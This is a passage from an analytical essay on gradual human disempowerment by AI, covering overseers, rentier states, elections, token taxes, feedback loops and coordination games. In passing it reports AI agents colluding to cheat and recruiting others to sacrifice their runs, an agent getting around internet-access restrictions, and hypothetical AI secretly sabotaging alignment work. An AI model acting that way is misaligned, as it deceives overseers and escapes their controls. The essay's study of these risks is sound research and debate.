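It also assumes that overseers don't share the faults of the systems they check. Suppose 1% of the freight company's decisions are bad, which is 3,000 an hour. An overseer that catches 95% of them misses 150. Adding an equally accurate second overseer that makes unrelated mistakes cuts that to about eight, but a copy of the first would miss the same 150. Companies that buy from a few AI developers might find it hard to get overseers that differ enough.

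The July incident gives owners reason to worry about AI systems' loyalty as well as their errors. Hundreds of agents that could have worked separately helped each other cheat, and some recruited others to sacrifice their own runs for what they called the collective. An owner therefore can't assume that AI systems will keep each other honest just because there are many of them. Agents assigned to supervise the others might not have joined in, but none of these agents had that job.

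Finally, the reply works only if the owner can afford to act on what she learns. Suppose her overseers report, accurately, that her agents are winning business by trapping small hauliers in contracts that will ruin them. She orders the agents to stop, and they do. If her rivals' agents carry on, her company loses customers to theirs. She has complete control over her own agents, but the hauliers are still ruined unless a government can stop all the companies at once.

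## Whether states would still serve people they do not need

A government could protect the small hauliers by banning ruinous contracts for all freight companies at once. Governments also run the courts that protect owners, and only they could tax machine-held capital heavily enough to stop it outgrowing people's. These remedies all assume that governments will keep acting in people's interests. They now have strong reasons to do so, but many of those reasons exist because governments need people.

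### What governments get from people

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because rulers relied on their subjects. European kings needed money and men to fight wars. Taking them by force was slow and expensive, so kings often had to bargain, and over the centuries these bargains helped produce parliaments and legal rights. Later governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law for similar reasons, and both became democracies after about two generations.

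Besides taxes and soldiers, governments need officials. A law has an effect only when a clerk, judge or police officer applies it, and each can use some discretion. Governments also need everyday compliance. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without anyone forcing them, and no government has the resources to force them all. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police and has to worry about coups and uprisings.

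### Replacing taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Taxes on work bring in about half of the tax revenue in rich countries. The European Commission's *Tax revenue rebounds in 2024 after decade-low in 2023* (2026) puts the share at 51.5% for the European Union, compared with 26.8% from consumption and 21.6% from capital. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does not calculate a single figure for work, but according to its *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions supplied 25.5% of the average member's tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax supplied 23.7%. Some income tax falls on pensions, dividends and self-employment income. Employees' pay accounted for 60–80% of income tax revenue in 15 of the 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) could separate these sources.

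If labour's share of income collapsed, no tax rate on wages could make up the loss. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a ceiling on what labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour receives 60% of income, but 9.5% when labour receives 10%. OECD governments collected 34.1% of GDP in all taxes in 2024.

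A government could still be rich in an economy run by AI systems, because it could tax AI companies. But it would no longer lose money when its people were sick, unskilled or out of work.

There is no sign yet that states depend less on workers for revenue. The share of EU tax revenue that comes from labour rose slightly in 2024, and the OECD (2025) reports that social contributions grew as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) advises policymakers not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will fall. The current figures fit her advice, but they come from economies that still need workers. The OECD is more cautious in *Financing of Social Protection* (2026). It considers AI's effect on jobs and wages uncertain, but lists technology that could replace labour among the pressures on the income that funds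 most social protection.

Replacing soldiers and police with machines would remove a different kind of restraint on governments. A government that antagonises its army risks being overthrown, either by the army itself or by others while the army stands aside. Individual soldiers may also refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives. Machines have no relatives, so whether they fired would depend on how someone had built and instructed them.

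Officials can refuse orders too. Kulveit and colleagues note that if someone can control AI administrators, those administrators wouldn't take bribes, build their own power bases or defy the government on grounds of conscience. The first two would be improvements. Courts and tax offices might work faster and more fairly, and a government that kept its human clerks and soldiers might fall behind rivals that replaced theirs. But a minister who wanted to cut off a town's food payments would no longer need several hundred people to cooperate.

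By then, people could do little by withholding their cooperation. A tax strike by the public would hardly matter to a government that gets its revenue from a few dozen companies. AI surveillance might also let the government predict protests and stop them before they grew.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already need little tax from their people because most of their revenue comes from rents on a resource such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay, compares AI to such a resource. AI would take enormous capital to develop, and a few companies and governments would control it. They would not need the public for revenue, so they would have less reason to pay for schools, health or welfare.

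The comparison gets its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Irwin and colleagues use the same comparison and claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, show that this is badly wrong about Oman. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat for decades afterwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to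 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear losing power. Sultan Qaboos took over Oman in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion, and spending on public services was one way to keep people from joining it. So oil money does not have to make a government neglect its people. But in an economy dominated by AI, a ruler with machine soldiers and good surveillance would have less to fear from a rebellion, and so less of this reason to spend on welfare.

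Norway is the most hopeful case. Its public investment fund holds over $1.7 trillion of oil wealth, more than $300,000 per person, and the country ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, similar to the third or so that Congo gets from mining. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for when government revenue in rich countries starts to look like that of resource states, but Norway and Congo show that where a government's money comes from does not determine how it treats its people.

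Norway was a working democracy before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points to its stable democracy since independence in 1905, capable officials with little corruption, sound courts and an active press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

That is good news for countries that are already solid democracies, but Norway's experience covers only part of the problem. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries. Its oil will also run out, which gives a government reason to support other industries and their workers. Saudi Arabia is now trying to diversify for that reason. AI would not run out, and it could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

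### Whether votes would keep their force

An election changes who governs only if officials and armed forces accept the result. Suppose a president loses and refuses to leave. Today she needs soldiers to guard her, clerks to carry out her orders and workers to keep the power stations running, and she loses power if enough of them refuse. If machines did these jobs, whether she stayed would depend on whose orders they obeyed. Machines might uphold the election result better than people do if they were built to obey only lawful orders and nobody could secretly change that.

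The treatment of pensioners is some evidence that votes can protect people who don't work. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, and the OECD expects ageing populations to push up spending on pensions, health and long-term care. But those governments can still get taxes and soldiers from workers, and workers have reason to support pensioners because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how voters would fare if none of them contributed anything the government needed.

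Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to matter less, even if everyone respects the results. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The laws may become too complicated for voters to judge, and an oversight board may need more AI to understand what it oversees.

Redistribution could make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the government economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. A worker who loses a benefit can look for a job, but if the government paid for everyone's food and rent, an official who could stop those payments could pressure any voter who had no other income.

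### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts much of this. But in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding extreme power. He sees little reason to think that well-aligned AI would leave every human powerless.

He starts with the economy. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own capital and can have AI systems invest it for them. Even if AI systems earn wages of their own, copying the systems may drive those wages down to the cost of running them, which would leave the systems nothing to save. If they still earn more than that, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

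He makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may produce most films, books and arguments, but people with money will decide what sells. Anyone who falls for harmful material will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

Davidson's objection is strongest when applied to government. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If alignment is solved, each of those people can have a truthful, superintelligent adviser that warns them they are about to lose everything. They would have every reason to listen, and few others to reach a deal with. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He cannot see how, in practice, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power in this way.

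Mildly misaligned AI could produce a more distinctive kind of gradual disempowerment, but Davidson doubts that mild misalignment would last. Developers could have millions of AI systems work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, they would help build better-aligned systems, which would do better work and reduce the misalignment further. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power. He also thinks that slow disempowerment would give people time to understand it and respond.

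Davidson guesses that a world in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme human power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Neither alternative would help most people. He agrees that governments could stop serving citizens whose labour had no value, and that this could concentrate power without a coup, because owners and leaders would only have to let markets and competition run while everyone else lost influence.

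Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In that scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of senior people across rival countries, and many of them distrust each other too much to make a deal. Companies sell AI that flatters its users, because truthful AI makes the companies look bad. People adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing, such as the view that machines deserve to replace them. They could end up using AI systems that return less than 1% of the value to them and divert the rest to the systems' own aims. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

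### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit replied in a comment that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that everyone could lose power only if AI were misaligned. If it means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts tolerably well, he thinks everyone could lose power even if AI were aligned.

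Kulveit also doubts that people at the top control the institutions they lead. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies charged and could spend the money. The office still collects in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it charges or how the money is spent. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to similarly serve the institution's interests, with nominal leaders approving what the systems have already decided.

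Kulveit's best argument is about whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they obey the government as an institution, perhaps no individual has real power over it. If they obey the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which he expects both officials and citizens to resist.

On culture, he replies that Davidson treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. For example, he says that anonymous X accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer.

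Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power knowing what had happened to others. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover than a slow drift. Davidson asked why leaders would not notice that government AI systems were bypassing them and change the systems' goals. He added that an AI faithful to a state's formal aims should protect the state's people, since protecting them is one of those aims.

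Davidson has the stronger argument about the last few people. Kings lost power to parliaments, ministers and officials, all of them human, and no institution is known to have kept running after everyone in it had lost control. But Kulveit's question about whom the systems obey doesn't depend on historical precedent, and neither of his answers is good for ordinary citizens.

### Living under either outcome

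If a few people held power, everyone else's survival would depend on what those few chose. The rulers would have some reasons to be decent, since they would need breathable air and food themselves, would have friends and relatives outside the ruling group, and might be able to support everyone with only a small part of their income. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers also had money and human feelings, and the country's children still went on dying at a rate above the regional average. People have often been able to wait for a bad ruler to die, but Davidson expects that older generations will not die off in this future.

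If no people held power, there would be no generous ruler who could decide to feed everyone else. Whether this would be worse than rule by a few people depends on what the AI systems would still do for humans. Davidson thinks that even imperfectly aligned systems would probably obey a demand to keep people alive, so humanity might lose nearly all its influence and still live in comfort. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which governments act to preserve themselves and treat people as a nuisance or a threat.

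An ordinary person therefore can't take much comfort from Davidson's objection. She loses her say in both cases. Under a few human rulers she has someone to appeal to, but they may also see her as a possible rival, and could decide to let her starve even if their machines worked perfectly.

### A tax on the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues want governments to prepare for the loss of labour taxes by taxing tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces. AI companies already bill many customers by the token. Under a 10% token tax, a company that billed a customer $100 for tokens would owe the government $10.

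The tax would apply only to final use. It would apply when a person pays an AI system for legal advice, but not when a company buys AI to run its warehouse. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) likewise separates final services from productive investment. Taxing AI that businesses use to make other things would discourage investment and slow economic growth.

The AI company would pay, and the cloud company whose computers ran the model would check the amount and report it. Irwin and colleagues propose three ways to check. The cloud company would first compare the reported token count with its own logs. If it couldn't verify the count, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, an approach borrowed from Norway's methods for preventing tax evasion. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. For now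 only the auditors' inspection would work, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two methods. Some AI companies also run their own data centres, so they would be checking their own payments.

The tax would go to the country where the customer lives, even if the computers were elsewhere. This matters for the many countries that use AI but have no large AI companies. It would also be harder for a company to avoid the tax by moving its computers to a tax haven.

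Companies could still avoid it in other ways. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, so an AI company could report the lowest count. It could also hide the tokens a model used while reasoning, or secretly switch to a cheaper model. A business could download a free model and run it on its own machines, where no cloud company would see the use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such machines. A simpler trick might be to label personal use as business use.

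A tax on the number of calculations would be easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues think it would track value badly. If a developer made its model twice as efficient, the same 1,000 tokens would need half the calculations and bring in half the tax, although they did the same work.

Powerful countries could block either tax. When European countries taxed digital services, many of them sold by American companies, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues hope that a group of countries acting together, perhaps led by the EU, would be harder to intimidate.

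They want legislatures to pass the tax early, before governments lose the incentive to look after people whose taxes no longer fund them. They also say the tax could take effect only once AI had transformed growth or profits had passed a threshold, so that it would not hold back useful technology. This would let voters set the rules while governments still need them, but a later government could repeal the law just when it began to matter.

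### Taxes that people cannot enforce

A token tax raises money only when people buy AI services, so it gives a government some reason to want people to have money to spend. Irwin and colleagues don't discuss this incentive, which is useful but weak. If a government gives someone $100 and she spends it all on AI services taxed at 10%, the government gets back at most $10, so a government interested only in revenue would not make the payment.

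The tax would also reach a shrinking share of the economy if machines bought more and more from other machines. A 10% tax on people's purchases would raise 6% of total AI sales if those purchases made up 60% of sales, but only 0.1% if they made up 1%. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to a stage in which people are still the main consumers. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. They compare taxing those systems to harvesting a living stock, such as fish. A large catch today leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value future income compared with income now.

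But the comparison with fish assumes that the AI systems can't refuse to pay the tax or persuade officials to lower it. Even if a government can collect the tax, the people it was meant for will get the money only if the government gives it to them. A tax on AI might even complete the change to a rentier state by giving the government a large income that doesn't depend on its people's work.

Davidson suggests turning tax revenue into private property. A government would tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision each year, and officials would have less power to punish someone by stopping their payments. A government can end annual payments by not renewing them, whereas to take back the investments it would have to seize them from millions of registered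 owners. The theft would be more obvious, but the owners would still need some way to stop it.

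## Whether people would notice the loss and reverse it

If a government seized those investments, millions of owners would notice at once. Slower losses are easier to miss, because people's share of income, property and political influence could shrink a little each year while their living standards rose. To stop the decline, people would have to recognise it, agree on what to do and still have enough power to do it.

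Past societies have recovered from institutions that seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these societies still ran on human work, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. In an AI-dominated economy, people could no longer count on having that influence or on such systems collapsing.

### How one loss leads to another

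Institutions can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm from one institution to another. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both the law and people's attitudes.

Suppose a law requires a human dispatcher to approve every lorry's route. A freight company lets AI agents do everything else, and its profits rise. It spends some of the money on lobbying for an exemption and on advertisements that make human dispatchers look slow and unsafe. The dispatchers' union could argue back, but it has already lost half its members and their dues. Public opinion shifts. Legislators don't want to lose the company's taxes, so they repeal the law. The company then dismisses its remaining dispatchers and makes even more money.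 When it campaigns against the next restriction, it has a bigger budget and fewer opponents.

Companies can also influence opinion through the social media sites they own. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

The total influence people lose in such a loop depends on how much each round of losses adds to the next. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence in the first round, and in each later round they lose k times as much as in the one before. If k is below 1, the total loss is 10/(1 − k), which is 20 units when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. There are good reasons to think k is above zero, but nobody has measured it.

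Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem instead of solving it. If voters let the state regulate AI-made media to protect them from manipulation, officials gain power over what people learn about the government. If voters instead take more direct control of the state, anyone who can manipulate voters gains influence over the state.

### What would make the loss permanent

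*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls people permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of getting it back. To have meaningful influence, people must be able to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI systems work, but they don't have to supervise every machine.

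This definition separates how much influence people have now from their chances of keeping or recovering it. Call the first H, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is a probability, given some process F, such as a steady transfer of decisions to AI:

Q = P(no permanent loss | F)

A country under foreign occupation may have an H close to 0 but a high Q, because its people still have the skills and allies they need to free themselves. A comfortable democracy that no longer trains anyone to run its power grid may have a high H and a falling Q. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate H or Q for any real case.

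They also point out that a loss isn't proven permanent just because people haven't recovered from it by a certain date. Even if people had been powerless for 50 years, an observer would still have to explain why they had no way to regain power. Kulveit and colleagues need such an explanation too, because they call the loss they fear "effectively irreversible". Part of the explanation is that strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work only against a state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

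Switching the machines off is a safe last resort only if people can take over their work in time. Suppose AI systems organise a city's food deliveries, the shops hold three days' food, and people would need three weeks to take over. The mayor has a working off switch and the legal right to use it, but doing so would leave the city without food for 18 days. If the city employed trained dispatchers who could take over in two days, she could use the switch safely. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend independent backup systems, human expertise and tested procedures for taking over. A company under competitive pressure has little reason to pay for idle staff, so people could lose the ability to take over without anyone deciding to give it up.

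Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate when the loss of control would become irreversible. The paper argues that governments keep responding to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Experts who could have foreseen the slow problems leave or move to emergency work, until rebuilding their skills costs more than any government will pay. In a simulation, governments reach that point after 15–20 years, or after 25–35 years if they adopt standard remedies such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These dates deserve little weight, since they come from one workshop paper's simulation of governments that don't yet exist. But it is plausible that people might fail to notice the loss because they no longer had the experts whose job was to look ahead.

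### Asking the machines what is coming

In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Greenblatt argued that people would see the danger because their AI systems would warn them. If developers solve single-single alignment, he said, people can ask a capable AI where their current path leads. If it answers that they will lose all power, they will do something else. Like Davidson, he expects powerful people to listen because they have so much to lose. He thinks this self-interest would keep some of them in power even if they didn't cooperate.

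Kulveit doubted that people would get useful advice from AI. He jokingly imagined an AI politely confirming that its user was losing power and that only massive government reform would help. It would then explain that it couldn't legally help anyone destabilise the government, and offer mental-health advice instead. A commercial AI does have to follow its developer's rules and the law as well as its user's wishes. As far as Kulveit could tell, nobody was seriously trying to build AI aligned to individual users.

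Another participant suggested that AI systems might not know the answer. Companies will train them for work that sells, and slow changes in a society provide little training data. An AI could therefore be very good at logistics but poor at predicting how automating logistics will affect democracy. This worry is reasonable for the early stages, when people make many of the important choices, but less convincing once AI systems do nearly all work, including social science.

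Kulveit also doubted that leaders would act on a warning, because he thinks they mostly serve their institutions, usually without noticing. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that very powerful people wouldn't ask for advice before their own organisations had deluded them. They probably would ask, since asking takes almost no effort.

Following the advice could put an organisation at a much greater disadvantage. One participant argued that if AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its human managers to think will not survive. Greenblatt replied that people don't have to make the decisions themselves, because a loyal AI could compete as fiercely as any other and leave people to decide what to do with the proceeds.

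He illustrated the disadvantage with two AI companies, A and B. Company A doesn't care whether people stay in control, and B does. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and whichever finishes first wins everything. If alignment is already solved, B loses almost nothing by insisting on loyal AI and wins about half the time. If it isn't, B might stop for a month to work on it. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. If the month's work has an even chance of success, B wins with loyal AI only one time in six.

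Greenblatt considers this a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment. The two sides disagree more deeply about whether safety would set B back once or slow its growth permanently. If B loses 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as A, it stays at 90% of A's size. If B grows at 14% a year and A at 15%, B falls to half A's size in about 79 years and keeps shrinking relative to A. Greenblatt expects a single setback, after which loyal AI systems help to align their successors. His opponent expects checking to keep taking substantial resources, so that people who skip it keep outcompeting those who don't.

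Like Davidson's objection, this argument protects only some people, and Greenblatt said that the typical person should not find it reassuring.

### When neither side can afford to hold back alone

Greenblatt acknowledged that advice might not be enough for problems that people can solve only by acting together. Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to keep people in charge of their industries and armies or hand the decisions to faster AI systems. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

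| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hands over** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A country that holds back alone gets nothing because its rival overtakes it, so both countries hand over control and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. An honest adviser could warn both governments about this outcome but would still have to tell each one that handing over control was its best move.

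A treaty could change the payoffs. If inspectors catch a violation with probability q and a violator who is caught loses f points, the expected penalty is qf. When qf is greater than 1, keeping people in charge is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 2 points, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations. That could be difficult, because an official who approves everything an AI recommends looks much like one who decides for herself.

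Repeated dealings also discourage cheating. If each country holds back only as long as the other does, a country that cheats gains one point once and then loses two points in every later round. The threat of those losses fails if a single round gives the cheating country a lead that the other can never close.

Agreements also have to include enough countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power.

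### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it. In the freight example, angry dispatchers might win public sympathy and get a stricter law. Such resistance would make k smaller and, if strong enough, could reverse the loop.

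Workers have resisted machines before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on its use. Many workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. But he also expects people whose living depends on AI companies to form an opposing camp.

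He doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere, because countries have different institutions. For example, the European Union's tradition of labour protection and social security might soften the shock of losing jobs.

Fear of future AI could also change events before the AI exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of a technological leap become strong enough to change how AI is developed or governed. A forecast of disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted on it.

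The criticism is mostly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but mainly to argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could defeat them. They say much less about resistance that begins while people still have power.

It is less clear that resistance would come in time. Jedlička accepts that his mechanisms may take years or decades, and that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before a sudden revolt. By then a revolt might be too weak, because people who lose their jobs have more grievances but less power to act on them. For example, 1,000 dockers can close a port by striking, but if the port needs only 20, the owner can replace them. Even the machine-breakers of the nineteenth century often had only a short-lived direct effect, and a failed revolt can strengthen the order it was meant to overturn. Resistance therefore has the best chance if people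 act on warnings, before they have suffered most of the losses.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies had both warnings and incidents to respond to. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The two-country game predicts this behavior from a player that can't rely on its rivals.

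OpenAI did hold back on its own. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it announced a broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

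These pauses show that a leading company can stop profitable work even when its rivals carry on. But OpenAI was reacting to incidents of misbehaviour by its own agents, which investigators could date and describe. A gradual loss of human influence might never produce such an incident. OpenAI also decides for itself when to resume the work.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same (*Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, Yeni Şafak, 2026). Neither company promised to slow down by a set amount.

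On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the game's terms, auditors may raise the chance of catching a violation, but the legal penalty is zero. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*), but the appointment doesn't make the accord binding.

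All these steps mainly concern dangerous AI systems. A company could satisfy its auditors, keep its agents under control and still replace all its human managers.

### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They would start by measuring it.

| Area | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending without human supervision |
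| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly create; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are |
| State | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security forces; how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes |

They admit that researchers don't know which levels would be dangerous, or how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that replaces their influence. A manager who approves 100 AI recommendations a day without reading them could count as having made 100 human decisions. Counting how often someone overrules the AI and gets her way would be more revealing.

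Researchers have tried related measurements on a small scale. The study of 802 software developers tracked how much code people still reviewed, and Anthropic's researchers estimated how often conversations with Claude could distort users' beliefs. But the first covers only one company and the second only one chatbot, so they can't show whether a whole country is losing control.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. Some American states have taken a small step in this direction by denying AI legal personhood, but token taxes are still a proposal. Companies gain more from evading such rules as the rules become more expensive, so the researchers expect these limits to be mostly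 stopgaps.

Other proposals would make people more effective. AI delegates could represent individuals and keep up with automated business and government. Greenblatt also expects people to have AI representatives, so the two sides agree on this remedy. It would work only if each delegate put its user's interests ahead of its developer's. Governments could also require laws and AI outputs to be understandable to people, or use conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a given policy passed. Traders might bet that a new law would reduce households' share of income, which would warn voters before the law took effect.

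Sahoo goes further and proposes making government deliberately less efficient. The constitution would protect the budgets of long-term planning bodies, even in a crisis, and people would have to deliberate on the most important decisions even if AI could decide faster. This would preserve the skills people would need to take back control. But a country that adopted these rules on its own would make decisions more slowly while its rivals sped up, so it would need either a safe lead over them or an agreement with them.

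## What people need to live and what machines would compete for

A typical person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, which averages roughly 100 watts, the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. Food for eight billion people therefore supplies about 0.8 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the energy people use for everything else at 633 exajoules a year, which is about 20 terawatts, or 2,500 watts per person.

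Food is harder to supply than electricity because growing it takes farmland, fresh water and a fairly steady climate. People also need breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. The body turns nearly all of its 100 watts into heat, which it has to shed. If the air is too hot and humid for sweat to evaporate, even a healthy person resting in the shade will overheat and die. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites research suggesting that 12°C of global warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. It also cites other research which found that a rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide.

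Machines need electricity, materials and a way to get rid of heat, but they can do without food, oxygen and mild weather. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.05 terawatts, which is about a sixteenth of the energy in people's food. But their demand has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years, and if that continued, they would use more energy than human bodies by the early 2040s. If humanoid robots drew 500 watts each, one for every person would add demand equal to five times the energy in people's food.

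Machines could kill vast numbers of people without anyone intending it. They could outbid people for land, energy and materials. The companies that make what people need could close for lack of customers. Or industry could change the environment until people couldn't survive in it. How soon any of this might happen depends on how fast machines multiply.

### How fast machines could multiply

If human labour no longer limited production, factories could build the robots that staff the next factories. Suppose an automated industrial sector worth $100 billion makes $100 billion of new machines, buildings and chips a year, after replacing what wears out. If its owners reinvest everything, it doubles in a year. If they reinvest half and people consume the rest, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months.

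Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gets almost exactly these doubling times from American data. He took the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaced the workers with robots and chips. He then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

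The early doublings would take longer, because few of the necessary robots and factories exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He cautiously assumes no new technology, but he also makes the bold assumption that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, which he says current systems are not close to.

Other forecasts are similar or faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a robot that costs $100,000 and earns back its price in under six months. This suggests that the number of robots could double within months even if their earnings alone paid for new ones. The paper also considers robots that reproduce as fast as fruit flies, though nobody knows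 how to build one.

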